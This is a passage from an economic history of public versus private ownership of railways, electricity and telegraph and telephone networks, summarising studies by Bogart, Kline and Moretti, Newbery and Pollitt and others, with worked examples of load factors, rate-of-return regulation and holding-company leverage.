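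The contracts let the government buy each railway in its 25th or 50th year, at the average market value of its shares over the previous three years. It bought all of them, then ran three itself and handed the other five to new companies led by directors of the old ones. These companies generally held less than a fifth of the capital, with a guaranteed return of only 3 to 4 per cent. The government still carried most of the risk but now also kept most of the profit.

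### Did nationalisation slow construction?

Bogart (2009) studied how such purchases affected the growth of railway networks in 35 countries and colonies from 1860 to 1912, using more than 1,200 combinations of country and year. His statistics, mostly from Britain's Board of Trade, gave the mileage that companies and states owned but not the mileage that changed hands. He therefore counted any fall in private mileage as nationalisation. In Russia, for example, private mileage fell from 9,480 to 8,421 between 1894 and 1895, while state mileage rose from 11,218 to 13,527. Bogart inferred that the state had bought about 1,059 miles and built about 1,250. This method overstates nationalisation if companies closed track and understates it if they opened new lines in the same year, but it does pick up known cases. Belgium's purchase of three large lines in 1897 appears as 453 miles in the following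 year.

Bogart first used a difference-in-differences test, which compared the change in network growth in countries that nationalised with growth elsewhere in the same years, so that a worldwide slump would not be mistaken for an effect of nationalisation. In the 2008 draft of the paper, small purchases made no visible difference. Before large ones, a country's network was typically growing about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than the average. In the year of purchase the gap widened to 4.6 points. Two to four years later it was still 0.8 points wider than before the purchase, though chance could explain a difference of that size. Growth started to fall a year before the large purchases, perhaps because companies expected them or because whatever was slowing construction also led the state to buy.

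Bogart used instrumental variables to deal with this problem. The method requires factors that affected the likelihood of nationalisation but had no separate influence on construction. He chose a country's legal tradition, the limits on its executive and its degree of democracy, and used only the variation in nationalisation that these predicted. He estimated that nationalising an extra 13 per cent of the network cut annual growth by about 1.3 percentage points, when average growth was 3.8 per cent.

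That is a large effect and a plausible one, but it is far from settled. It is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it depends heavily on the instruments. An ordinary regression with the same controls gives an effect less than a tenth as large, which is indistinguishable from zero. Bogart trusts the larger figure because governments decided when to nationalise partly on the growth they expected, and an ordinary regression cannot allow for that. One problem with the instruments is that an unchecked ruler could scare off railway investors without nationalising anything. Bogart controls for national income and for the extra interest that risky governments paid on their bonds, which should capture some of this fear. The instruments also passed a statistical test for conflict among them, but that test is informative only if at least one of them is valid.

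Nationalisation could have slowed construction in several ways. Investors may have feared a forced sale at a low price. Switzerland's concessions had promised independent arbitration if the state bought the lines, but a law of 1896 abolished that right. The government later offered an average of 406 francs for shares that had traded at 445. A state with a monopoly could also wait for traffic to appear, whereas competing companies had to build early to claim a route. Finally, a treasury that was supporting bankrupt railways had less to spend on new ones.

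Slower growth may have been desirable, as Bogart acknowledges. If companies had built too much, as Casson argues they did in Britain and White in the American West, a government that stopped adding lines was correcting a mistake. Society lost only if another mile of track would have returned more than other uses of the money. Bogart cites an estimate that additional railways in Brazil returned as much as 8 per cent to society before 1913, which suggests that poor countries lost by building less. He thinks the answer is less clear for rich countries.

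### Did it raise costs?

Bogart (2010), in *A global perspective on railway inefficiency and the rise of state ownership*, estimated the lowest running cost at which each country's railways could have carried their traffic between 1880 and 1912, and treated spending above that level as inefficiency. Inefficiency rose where states nationalised more lines and fell where they built more of their own. Overall, the growth of state ownership reduced inefficiency in most countries.

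Private ownership did not guarantee efficiency either. *Efficiency among Private Railway Companies in a Weakly Regulated System* applied a similar method to British railway companies between 1893 and 1912. It found substantial inefficiency that did not decline over time, and attributed it largely to shareholders' failure to control managers.

India allows a better comparison because the government bought all the original companies on dates fixed by contract decades earlier, so it could not pick the best railways or wait for a good year. Bogart and Chaudhary (2012), in *Regulation, Ownership, and Costs*, followed the main Indian railways from 1874 to 1912 and allowed for each line's own trend. After a takeover, working expenses, which include wages, fuel, maintenance and administration, were 14 per cent lower on average. The government employed fewer people, including fewer Europeans, who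 were expensive to employ. Accidents did not increase, and the largest savings came 11 to 15 years after takeover, so a quick cut in maintenance does not explain them.

The result looks less impressive in Bogart and Chaudhary's 2015 paper, which counted capital as well as labour and fuel and found that productivity hardly changed. The long-run effect lay between a fall of 7 per cent and a rise of 8 per cent. Railways used more capital per worker after takeover, so at least part of the saving on wages probably came from using more equipment, which working expenses do not include. Fares did not change either. This is still a much better result for the state than research on privatisation would suggest, since one survey they cite reports an average productivity gain of 20 per cent when firms move into private hands.

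These findings can all be true. A government that refuses to build loss-making branches will do badly on network growth but well on running costs. A government that buys a railway also inherits its staff and duplicate routes, and sometimes a bankrupt company, as in Brazil and Mexico, whereas one that builds a railway can choose the layout and hire from scratch. This may be why inefficiency rose with purchases and fell with construction, although the states able to finance new lines may simply have been better run.

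India was an exception to the average for purchases partly because the state replaced guaranteed companies, which mostly did not keep the savings when they cut costs. Hart and colleagues' model predicts lower costs under private ownership because the owner keeps those savings. The takeovers also brought lower guarantees and closer supervision, so the Indian studies cannot isolate the effect of ownership itself.

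Bogart and Chaudhary point to two other unusual features. The colonial government depended on the railways to move troops and, by 1912, for about 35 per cent of its gross revenue, and it did not answer to voters. They quote a saying that the economist Alfred Marshall recorded in the early 1900s, that in a democracy "state railways corrupt politics and politics corrupt state railways". When farmers and merchants asked the colonial government to extend the East Indian Railway into less populated districts, it refused because the lines would not pay, which kept costs down but limited access.

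### Japan's debts

Japan later had the kind of trouble the saying describes. Its army had long wanted the state to own the railways, and ministers pointed to Prussia's profits. Parliament rejected a nationalisation bill in 1891 but passed one in 1906, after members wrestled in the chamber. The state bought 17 companies over the next two years. The American economist Ernest Dewsnup claimed that construction then slowed, but Bogart's estimate for Japan shows almost no change.

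In 1949 the government put the network under a state corporation, Japanese National Railways (JNR). In 1964 JNR opened the world's first high-speed line, between Tokyo and Osaka. It began to lose money that year and did so every year until its abolition. Cars and lorries were taking its traffic, parliament controlled its fares for much of this period, and politicians pressed for rural lines. JNR borrowed to cover its losses, and by 1987 it and related bodies had long-term debts of about ¥37 trillion, roughly a tenth of Japan's GDP.

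In April 1987 the government split JNR into six regional passenger companies and a freight company. A separate public body took on about ¥25 trillion of the debt and was supposed to repay it by selling land and shares. Interest added to the debt faster than the sales reduced it, and in 1998 most of what remained, by then about ¥28 trillion, passed to taxpayers. Japan's losses had built up for more than two decades before anyone had to pay them, whereas British shareholders had absorbed the losses of the 1840s within a few years.

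The three companies on the main island, Honshu, became profitable, and the government sold all its shares in them. It later sold the company on Kyushu, but it still owns those on the more thinly populated islands of Hokkaido and Shikoku, as well as the freight company. It is hard to tell how much private ownership contributed to the success on Honshu, because the new companies started with far less debt and fewer staff, in the middle of an economic boom, and served the busiest routes in the country.

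### Britain since 1948

Britain nationalised its railways on 1 January 1948, giving shareholders in the four main companies government-guaranteed stock. From the mid-1950s revenue no longer covered running costs. In 1963 Richard Beeching, the chairman of the British Railways Board, proposed closing nearly a third of the network. The network shrank from almost 20,000 miles in 1948 to about 11,000 by the mid-1970s. The state had removed more track than the 7,000 miles Casson considers surplus, although road competition had made many once-useful lines unprofitable.

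Between 1994 and 1997 a Conservative government broke up British Rail. The track went to Railtrack, a listed company that failed in 2001. Network Rail, a non-profit, replaced it. Three leasing companies bought the trains, and 25 operators won short franchises to run passenger services. Bidders for the franchises stated the subsidy they would accept or the premium they would pay the government.

A franchise put only limited risk on the operator, which owned neither track nor trains. An operator that had forecast too many passengers could give up the contract and lose the money it had pledged, but the government still had to keep the service running. On the main line from London to Edinburgh, three private operators in a row left early between 2007 and 2018, and the government ran the trains itself after the second and third. Passenger journeys more than doubled between the mid-1990s and 2019,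 but economic growth and crowded roads would have caused some of that increase under any owner. When passenger numbers collapsed during the pandemic in 2020, the government took over the revenue risk and paid companies a fee to run the trains.

A 2024 Act requires the government to take over passenger services as the private contracts end, so it avoids the cost of buying out the operators. By October 2026 the state ran 10 of the 14 operators under contract to the Department for Transport, according to the department's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways' services into public ownership* (2026). Great Western Railway is due to follow on 13 December 2026, Avanti West Coast on 7 March 2027, and the rest by the end of 2027.

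Great British Railways, the state body meant to run both track and trains, does not yet exist. The Bill to create it was still before Parliament on 9 November 2026, when ministers proposed protecting discounts for veterans (*Railways Bill veterans and service personnel amendment*, 2026). The campaign group We Own It objects that the Bill would undo the 2024 Act's principle that train operators must be wholly publicly owned (*Read our letter to Heidi Alexander*).

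Private leasing companies still own most of the trains. They have paid shareholders more than £2.5 billion in dividends over the past decade, according to *The Railways Bill must secure public ownership of rolling stock* (Association of British Commuters, 2026). The government said in autumn 2026 that it would consider buying new trains outright, case by case, as each fleet comes up for replacement.

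## Why did electricity come under regulated companies, town councils and national boards?

Electricity began as a local business, unlike railways, which joined towns, so national parliaments usually decided who could build them. The first power stations could supply customers only within about a mile, and their cables ran under streets that belonged to the town, so an electricity company dealt first with the council. Then generators grew larger and lines grew longer. By the 1920s the area that one supplier could serve most cheaply was much bigger than a town, and countries organised supply on that scale in quite different ways.

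### Edison's backers and the city franchise

In October 1878, a year before Thomas Edison had a practical lamp, investors including partners of the banker J. P. Morgan formed the Edison Electric Light Company. They paid $50,000 for a sixth of the shares, and Edison took the rest in return for his lighting patents. A sister company opened a power station on Pearl Street in Manhattan in 1882, and Morgan's office was among its first customers. In other cities, local firms licensed the patents. Many were short of cash and paid for equipment partly in their own shares and bonds, so manufacturers acquired stakes in electricity companies across the country. In 1892 Morgan helped merge Edison's manufacturing business with a rival to form General Electric, and Edison lost control.

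American cities regulated these suppliers through franchises, contracts that let a company dig up the streets. According to the economic historian Werner Troesken, a franchise typically lasted 20 to 50 years and set a maximum price and a minimum standard of service. The maximum was often a fixed dollar amount, and because prices in general were falling, one that was strict when the council signed the contract might no longer protect customers 15 years later.

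Councillors could also make money from franchises. In 1897 a group of Chicago aldermen granted a 50-year franchise to the Commonwealth Electric Company, which existed only on paper. They expected the city's main supplier to pay to get rid of it. But that supplier's president, Samuel Insull, had already secured exclusive rights to buy the leading American manufacturers' equipment in Chicago, so the new company could not have built a power station. Insull bought it for $50,000.

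Some towns avoided such bargaining by owning the supply. In 1902 municipal enterprises ran 815 of the country's 3,620 power stations. *Property Rights versus Public Spirit* (Hausman and Neufeld, 1991) compared public and private suppliers using figures that the federal Commissioner of Labor collected in 1897 and 1898, before state regulation could affect the result. It measured each supplier against the best performers with similar inputs and outputs, and found that the municipal plants were significantly more efficient. But towns chose whether to own a plant, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the towns that did and those that didn't.

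### Why Insull asked for regulation

Insull had been Edison's secretary before he took over the small Chicago Edison company in 1892. Electricity was too expensive to store in bulk, so a supplier needed enough generators to meet the year's peak demand and paid interest on them all year. Load factor is average demand as a percentage of that peak.

Suppose some houses use 600 kilowatts (kW) for four hours every evening, and a factory uses 600 kW for ten hours during the day. Generating capacity costs $20 per kW a year, so 600 kW costs $12,000. Separate suppliers would need two sets of generators, but a single supplier could serve both with one set.

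| Customers | Electricity used per day | Load factor | Capacity cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses alone | 2,400 kWh | 17% | 1.37 cents |
| Factory alone | 6,000 kWh | 42% | 0.55 cents |
| Both on one system | 8,400 kWh | 58% | 0.39 cents |

Insull offered low rates to tramways and factories to fill the hours when his generators would have stood idle. He also adopted a meter he had seen in Brighton, which recorded a customer's peak demand as well as total use. Serving different kinds of customer on one system saves money, which strengthens the case for having only one supplier, though a council could have made the same saving as easily as a company.

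In June 1898 Insull made that case to his industry's trade association, of which he was president. He proposed that a company receive an exclusive franchise and in return let public officials control its rates, as Giberson recounts in *Samuel Insull's Argument for State Regulation of Monopoly Electric Utilities*. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin set up commissions to regulate electricity companies, and nearly every state had followed by about 1920, according to *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*.

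Historians disagree about why companies came to want state regulation. Bradley (1996), in *The Origins of Political Electricity*, attributes it to business and political opportunism and denies that the market had failed. According to Giberson's summary in *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation*, the economic historian John Neufeld thinks companies preferred state regulation because the state was less likely than a council to exploit their sunk costs.

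If Neufeld is right, regulation should have made lenders feel safer. A company with a legal monopoly did not have to fear a price war, and a state commission was further removed than a city council from the voters who would benefit from a rate cut. The courts also required regulators to allow a fair return on the company's property. Cheaper borrowing mattered a great deal in this industry. If a supplier has invested $5 for every $1 of annual revenue, cutting its cost of capital by one percentage point saves 5 cents per dollar of revenue.

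Hausman and Neufeld (2002), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, used data on individual companies' bonds from 1910 to 1919 and found that state regulation lowered borrowing costs, but only slightly. Taggart, in *Effects of Regulation on Utility Financing*, studied several episodes between 1912 and 1979 and found evidence that regulation affected how companies financed themselves, particularly in the commissions' early years. Neither result settles the argument about motives, since lenders would also have welcomed a commission that let a monopoly overcharge.

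### The formula and its side effects

The commissions turned most American electricity companies into regulated utilities. They generally set prices by rate-of-return regulation:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (permitted return × capital base).

Operating costs include fuel, wages and depreciation. The capital base is what the company has invested in plant and lines, less the depreciation it has already charged. Suppose a company has operating costs of $6 million and a capital base of $50 million, and the commission permits a return of 8 per cent. The company may collect $10 million, which covers its operating costs and a $4 million return. If it expects to sell 200 million kilowatt-hours, the average price is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

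Now suppose the managers find a way to save $1 million a year. The company keeps the saving until the commission next reviews its rates. Allowed revenue then falls to $9 million, and shareholders again get $4 million. According to Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram in *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, economists generally think this system limits excess profits fairly well but gives managers little reason to cut costs. Unlike the private owner in Hart and colleagues' model, a company under this formula keeps little of what it saves.

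In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out a second problem. If the permitted return is higher than what the company pays for capital, every extra dollar of investment is profitable, even when it is wasteful. Suppose the company in the example can raise money at 6 per cent and installs $10 million of automatic equipment to replace workers who cost $500,000 a year. Ignoring depreciation, the equipment costs $600,000 a year to finance, so society loses $100,000. The company may now collect $800,000 more for its larger capital base and $500,000 less for operating costs. Customers therefore pay $300,000 more, of which $200,000 goes to shareholders as profit.

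In general, let the company earn revenue R from capital K and labour L. It pays a wage w and a cost of capital r, and its permitted return is s, with s greater than r. It maximises R − wL − rK while keeping R − wL no higher than sK. If λ is the value to the company of a slight loosening of that limit, it chooses the mix of inputs at which

(marginal product of capital) ÷ (marginal product of labour) = [r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)] ÷ w.

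An unregulated firm would set the same ratio equal to r/w. Since λ lies between 0 and 1, the regulated company acts as though capital were cheaper than it is and uses too much of it for the output it produces.

The argument depends on s being above r and on prices adjusting quickly to costs. In the 1970s, some studies testing it on American power stations found excess capital and others did not. The incentive also depends on the state of the economy. The Cato Institute's *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* describes rate-of-return regulation as working smoothly until the late 1960s. For most of that time, larger stations were making electricity cheaper, so companies seldom had to ask for a price increase. In the inflation of the 1970s, some companies' actual returns fell below the cost of new capital, which gave them an incentive to build too little rather than too much.

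### Control through thin layers of shares

State commissions regulated the companies that ran power stations, but holding companies increasingly owned these operators. General Electric set up the Electric Bond and Share Company in 1905 to hold utility securities it had taken as payment. Insull formed Middle West Utilities in 1912. Holding companies gave small-town suppliers access to experienced engineers and to investors in New York or Chicago. They also let their promoters control a great deal of property with very little money.

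In the example below, each company raises 60 per cent of its capital from bonds, 20 per cent from preferred shares (which pay a fixed dividend but carry no vote) and 20 per cent from ordinary voting shares. Each holding company's only asset is half the voting shares in the company beneath it, which for simplicity counts as enough for control here.

| $ million | Assets | Bonds | Preferred shares | Voting shares | Cost of half the votes |
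|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Lower holding company | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Upper holding company | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A promoter with $100,000 controls $100 million of power stations and lines. Suppose the bonds pay 5 per cent and the preferred shares 6 per cent, and the operating company earns $7 million before paying either. It pays $4.2 million to the bondholders and preferred shareholders, which leaves $2.8 million for the voting shares, a return of 14 per cent. Half of that $2.8 million goes to the lower holding company, which earns 49 per cent on its own voting shares after making its fixed payments. The upper holding company earns 224 per cent on its voting shares.

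If the operating company's earnings fall to $4.5 million, it can still pay its bondholders and preferred shareholders in full, but only $300,000 remains for the voting shares. The lower holding company receives half of that and owes $300,000 in interest, so it defaults, and the upper company receives nothing. A drop in earnings of just over a third ruins both holding companies, even though the operating company keeps supplying electricity.

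By 1932 eight groups controlled nearly three-quarters of the private electricity industry. Many holding companies sold engineering and management services to the suppliers they controlled, at prices they set themselves. Under the rate-of-return formula, a supplier could pass these fees on to its customers as operating costs. A group could also sell property between its own companies at an inflated price and try to add the difference to the capital base. A state commission had little power to inspect the books of a holding company in another state.

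Insull added two more layers at the top of his group in 1928 and 1929, partly to keep a rival investor from taking control, and borrowed from banks against the shares. When share prices fell, the banks took the collateral. Middle West Utilities went into receivership in April 1932, and many small investors lost their savings, but Insull's main operating company in Chicago survived. Juries acquitted Insull of fraud and embezzlement.

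Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, which gained the power to approve their new securities and service contracts. The Act also required most groups to shrink to a single connected system, with no more than two layers of holding company above the operating companies. The industry fought the Act in court until 1946. By the mid-1950s the commission had broken up most of the large groups, usually by distributing shares in the operating companies to the holding companies' investors. The operating companies remained private, and the states continued to regulate their rates. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

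### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The federal government also entered the electricity business. In May 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a state enterprise meant to modernise one of the poorest regions in the country. Its programme covered 163 counties and included dams, roads, flood control and a 650-mile navigation canal (Kline and Moretti, 2013, *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*). The TVA sold electricity at reduced rates, mainly to municipal enterprises and cooperatives in the region. By 1945 it was the largest electricity supplier in the United States.

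President Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power to serve as a yardstick for judging private companies' prices. The companies objected that the comparison was unfair, because federal money had paid for the dams and the TVA paid no federal income tax. In the early 1950s the subsidy was worth about $750 a year (in 2000 dollars) to a typical household in the region, or roughly 10 per cent of its income. In 1959 Congress required the TVA's power business to finance itself, and the subsidy fell to almost nothing.

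To estimate how the valley would have developed without the programme, Kline and Moretti compared the TVA counties with 828 counties in six of the other regions where Congress had considered setting up similar authorities. Congress had dropped those plans, made in the 1930s and 1940s, after political quarrels. Kline and Moretti also compared the TVA counties separately with the rest of the South and the rest of the country. They adjusted for 38 characteristics of the counties in 1920 and 1930, including wages, literacy and the share of workers in farming. After these adjustments, the TVA counties and the others had grown at much the same rate before the programme.

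Between 1940 and 1960, employment in both farming and manufacturing grew about 10 to 12 percentage points faster per decade in the TVA counties than elsewhere. After the subsidies ended, the gains in farming disappeared, but manufacturing jobs kept growing faster until at least 2000. Kline and Moretti estimate the long-run benefits to the nation at $23.8 billion and the costs at $17.3 billion. All of the net benefit came from the infrastructure, because other regions lost as much productivity from having fewer factories as the valley gained from factories clustering there.

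This is good evidence that the investment was worth making, but much weaker evidence about state ownership, because no private company received the same subsidy to build the same dams and roads. Electricity may not have been the main cause. Kline and Moretti cite another study that found that residents with TVA power paid about the same for it as people elsewhere, although large manufacturers paid less.

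### How Britain built a grid without buying the power stations

In Britain, councils had a strong position from the beginning. Under an Act of 1882, a company needed the local council's approval to supply a town, and the council could choose to supply it instead. An Act of 1888 let councils buy out a private supplier after 42 years. By the end of the First World War, Greater London had about 70 suppliers, using ten different frequencies and 24 different voltages. These differences made it hard for neighbouring suppliers to share generators, so each kept its own reserve for breakdowns, and few could use the largest and cheapest machines.

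In 1926 a Conservative government found a solution that left the stations with their owners. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board, a public body with no shareholders and with members appointed by the transport minister. The Board raised money by selling fixed-interest stock without a government guarantee, and used contractors to build a national network of high-voltage lines between 1927 and 1933. It selected the most efficient stations, told their owners when to run them, and bought all their output at cost. It then sold electricity in bulk to local suppliers, including the stations' owners. Companies and towns still owned the stations, but the Board had gained much of the residual control without buying them.

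The benefit was much like the one in the table of houses and factories, but on a national scale. Suppliers could share their reserves, and the cheapest stations could run for longer. By the mid-1930s Britain had roughly caught up with the best American practice.

In *The Comparative Efficiency of Public and Private Enterprise in Britain* (1985), James Foreman-Peck and Michael Waterson compared the costs of municipal and company power stations between the wars, allowing for differences in size and in how heavily each station ran. Large municipal stations broadly did as well as large company ones, and the weak performers were mostly small municipal stations. Scale explains that pattern better than ownership does. Ownership may still have contributed indirectly, because a council had political reasons to keep a small station open and could not easily expand beyond its boundary.

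### National ownership in Britain and France

The Board had no power over local distribution, where more than 500 municipal enterprises and companies still sold electricity at different voltages and prices. Attempts to merge them in the 1930s failed, partly because neither the towns nor the companies would give way. The Labour government nationalised them all on 1 April 1948. Company shareholders received government-guaranteed stock. Towns got little more than relief from the debts on their electricity systems, although many had spent decades building them. From 1958 the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) ran the power stations and the grid in England and Wales, and twelve regional boards sold the electricity.

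France had nationalised two years earlier. In 1944 the wartime Resistance had called for the nation to take back its energy sources, and many people blamed private companies for building too little before the war. The country was short of coal and needed dams that would take years to repay their cost. In April 1946 parliament merged more than a thousand private companies into Électricité de France (EDF), a state enterprise with a near-monopoly of generation, transmission and distribution. Shareholders received bonds that the state would redeem over 50 years, with at least 3 per cent interest and a small share of the industry's revenue. The law left municipal suppliers in place, and some still operate. EDF later used its central control to build a standard series of nuclear plants.

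In both countries, the practical arguments for nationalising the electricity supply concerned coordination and capital. Neither country acted on evidence that public power stations ran more cheaply. In Britain the Board had already solved the problem of coordinating generation, so the practical case for buying the power stations was weaker than the case for merging distributors.

### Who gained when Britain sold its power stations?

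In 1990 a Conservative government split the CEGB into three generating companies and a grid company. It sold the regional suppliers that December and most of its shares in two of the generating companies in 1991, but kept the nuclear stations. Generators now bid each day to supply a wholesale market.

Newbery and Pollitt (1997) calculated whether restructuring and privatising the CEGB was worthwhile in *The Restructuring and Privatisation of Britain's CEGB*. They compared the industry's actual and forecast costs with what costs would have been if the CEGB had stayed under state ownership. Since nobody knows what the CEGB would have done, their appendix sets out two scenarios. In the one less favourable to the CEGB, it builds more nuclear capacity and pays more for British coal.

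Their central estimate is that costs fell permanently by 5 per cent a year compared with continued state ownership. The main benefits came from more efficient generation, the switch away from nuclear power and lower emissions. They subtract restructuring costs, which were about £2.1 billion up to 1996 according to the companies' accounts, and money that generators spent too early on new gas-fired stations. Some of the benefit came from cancelling the state's plans for nuclear power, which a government could have done without selling anything.

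Producers gained more than the whole saving, so consumers and the government together lost. The government's share is uncertain, because *The Restructuring and Privatisation of the Electricity Distribution and Supply Businesses* (Domah and Pollitt, 2000) summarises the same study as finding that taxpayers benefited along with shareholders. EDF also gained. The appendix assumes that the CEGB would have paid EDF about half the market price for imported electricity, whereas after 1990 EDF received the full price plus a premium for non-fossil power. This helps explain why about a quarter of the net gains left Britain, a figure from a shorter account of the analysis, *The Restructuring and Privatization of the U.K. Electricity Supply*.

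The regional distributors also did well at first. Britain capped their prices instead of their profits. Under this system, called RPI−X, prices may rise each year by inflation minus a figure X, which the regulator fixes for four or five years. If inflation is 3 per cent and X is 2, prices may rise by 1 per cent. The company keeps any savings it makes before the next review. In 1990 the government set the first caps so generously that some distributors could raise their charges by 2.5 per cent a year more than inflation. Their profits rose sharply, and by 1994 most customers had seen no benefit in their bills. The regulator imposed large cuts in charges from 1995, and a one-off tax in 1997 took £2.1 billion from the electricity companies.

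Weak competition caused much of customers' losses in the early years. In 1990 two companies owned 70 per cent of generating capacity and could keep wholesale prices high, as Green and Haskel explain in *Seeking a Premier-League Economy*. Green and Haskel also reviewed studies of several privatised British industries and concluded that productivity rose with competition and with restructuring before the sale, but was not clearly linked to the sale itself.

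*Ownership and Competition* (Triebs and Pollitt, 2015) separates these influences more carefully for power stations. Privatisation came several years before strong competition, so they looked for when productivity at British plants changed, using similar American plants as a control group. Privatisation raised output per worker by about 50 per cent. They attribute this to better management and the end of political interference in staffing, which had given unions more power. Privatisation did not improve fuel efficiency, probably because the CEGB's engineers already cared about it. Fuel efficiency improved by up to 15 per cent in the later 1990s, after the regulator made the two big generators sell some of their plants to competitors.

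So ownership did matter for staffing, where the state had employed more people than customers needed. But a sale was not always necessary to cut jobs. Nuclear Electric, which the state owned until 1996, cut its workforce from 14,415 to 8,815 in the six years after 1989–90 while raising its output by almost half. Some of the extra output came from a new reactor and from older ones that had begun to work properly, but a state enterprise that faced a market and expected to be sold clearly could shed staff.

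### American plants face competition

The United States tried competition with less change of ownership. Every state held hearings in the 1990s on opening its electricity industry to competition, and 23 states and the District of Columbia passed laws to do so by 2000. Utilities in these states had recovered their costs through the rate-of-return formula, but now they would have to sell power at a market price and could keep any savings.

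Fabrizio and colleagues studied large American fossil-fuel plants, using 10,079 annual observations from 1981 to 1999. They measured how each plant changed over time, then compared the changes at private plants in states that passed reform laws with those at private plants in states that did not. They also compared the private plants in reform states with plants owned by cooperatives, towns or the federal government, which the reforms mostly did not affect.

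A breakdown can raise a plant's maintenance spending while reducing its output, so a simple comparison would confuse breakdowns with inefficiency. To avoid this, Fabrizio and colleagues used only the changes in output predicted by total electricity demand in the state. This lowered the estimated fall in non-fuel expenses at private plants in reforming states from 9 per cent to 5 per cent, relative to private plants in other states. Employment fell by 3 per cent on the same comparison. Relative to government and cooperative plants, private plants in reforming states cut employment by 6 per cent and non-fuel expenses by about 12 per cent.

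These savings came almost entirely from plants that had not been sold, because plants left the data when utilities sold them to unregulated companies. Many of the savings began before a law had passed, when managers could see competition coming. Public plants were under much less pressure, so the larger gap with public and cooperative plants may not mean that private owners respond better to it. Fabrizio and colleagues note that earlier research had given mixed results on whether public or private utilities were more efficient under traditional regulation.

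Customers did not necessarily benefit. In the states that deregulated, costs fell modestly but generators raised their markups by more, and prices went up.

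## Why was the telephone a private monopoly in America and a government service in most of Europe?

When the telegraph reached the public in the 1840s, most countries already had a state post office with a monopoly on letters. A telegram is much like a letter sent by wire, so governments had an organisation that could run the telegraph, and postal revenue to protect if somebody else ran it. Their decisions about the telegraph largely determined who would own the telephone 30 years later.

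### Congress pays for a telegraph and lets it go

In 1843 Congress gave Samuel Morse $30,000 to build a telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore, and he sent his first message in May 1844. Commercial service began the following April at one cent for every four characters. In its first three months the line took in $193.56 and cost $1,859.05 to run, according to History of Computer Communications.

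Samuel Morse offered to sell the government his telegraph patent for $100,000. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that the Postmaster General and the politician Henry Clay both supported a public system. Clay feared that private owners would "monopolize intelligence", since anyone who heard distant news first could trade on it. Congress declined Morse's offer, and private companies built the rest of the network. By 1866 one of them, Western Union, dominated it.

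That year Congress gave the government an option to buy the lines at a price set by five independent appraisers. Like Gladstone's option on the British railways, it went unused. President Ulysses Grant argued in 1871 that the post office would charge less and run wires to places where companies would not build. Gardiner Hubbard, who later led the first Bell telephone company, proposed a single private company with special privileges from the government. Congress divided between the two plans and passed neither. By 1914 its members had introduced more than 70 bills for a postal telegraph, and committees had reported in favour 16 times. President William Taft opposed the idea in 1912 because he had seen no evidence that the government could run the wires more cheaply, and he did not want so many more people on the public payroll.

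### What Britain bought in 1870

Hochfelder (2000), in *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement*, calls the British example the rallying point for American reformers. In Britain, pressure for a state telegraph came from chambers of commerce, which thought telegrams too expensive and too often inaccurate, and from newspapers, which resented the telegraph companies' control of news. Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, promised that a state system would cut prices, reach more places and pay for itself.

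The government first offered the companies the capital their shareholders had paid in, an arbitrator's award for future growth and a further sum for the compulsory sale. Hansard for July 1868 records that they refused. The government eventually paid 20 times each company's net profit for the year to June 1868. The companies had cut maintenance and stopped expanding after the debate over nationalisation began in 1866, which raised their profits and so the price.

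*The British State Telegraphs* (1907), by the American economist Hugo Meyer, puts the purchase price at about $40 million (£8 million), compared with a first estimate of $15 million to $20 million. Meyer wrote to argue against public ownership, but he did not blame the price for the telegraphs' later financial troubles. By about 1880, ten years after the purchase, the telegraphs were covering their interest. Then the House of Commons overrode ministers and cut the minimum charge from a shilling to sixpence. Newspapers already had a special rate that even Scudamore thought unprofitable. The clerks, who had votes and unions, pressed MPs for higher pay, and nearly 450 of the 670 members elected in 1906 had promised to support an inquiry into postal wages.

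Running costs averaged more than 92.5 per cent of revenue, although Scudamore had forecast 51 to 56 per cent. In the year to March 1901 the system lost £237,641, plus £294,860 in interest on the purchase, which together came to about a penny and a half per telegram. But use had grown from roughly 6.5 million messages in 1868 to 92 million in 1902–03. Part of the deficit, which Meyer counted as waste, was a subsidy to people who sent telegrams. That does not settle whether taxpayers should have subsidised newspapers and betting on horse races.

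### Competition arrives in America

Alexander Graham Bell's two main telephone patents, of 1876 and 1877, gave his company and its successors a monopoly until they expired in 1893 and 1894. These companies formed the Bell System, and American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) became their parent. During the monopoly, Bell concentrated on businesses in cities. After the patents expired, local investors started "independent" companies in the small towns and suburbs Bell had neglected, and farmers strung their own lines, often through cooperatives.

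Janson and Yoo report that the number of telephones grew by about 6 per cent a year before 1894 and about 20 per cent afterwards. By 1902 more than half of all cities with over 5,000 people had competing companies. Bell refused to connect its subscribers to those of its rivals, and most independents were not keen to connect with Bell either. If 600 people in a town used Bell and 400 used the independent, a doctor who wanted all of them as patients had to rent two telephones. Even so, someone who rented both could typically reach five to ten times as many people as during the monopoly, for less than a single Bell telephone had cost then.

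Competition lowered Bell's prices and profits, and the company struggled to raise money for new lines. By 1907 it had only about half of the country's telephones. Bankers associated with J. P. Morgan took control and made Theodore Vail president. Vail, a former head of the government's Railway Mail Service, bought some of the independent companies that competed with Bell and agreed with others to divide territory.

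### Vail's case for one system

Vail wanted a telephone system that was "universal, interdependent and intercommunicating". He argued that each subscriber gains when others join, which economists now call a network effect. If a town had two separate networks, people would have to pay for both to reach every subscriber. Vail concluded that one organisation should run the whole system. Because no competitor would hold down its prices, he dropped AT&T's long-standing objection to regulation and accepted that public commissions should control its rates. He used "universal service" chiefly to mean that any subscriber could call any other, although AT&T also said in 1910 that some kind of connection should be within everyone's reach.

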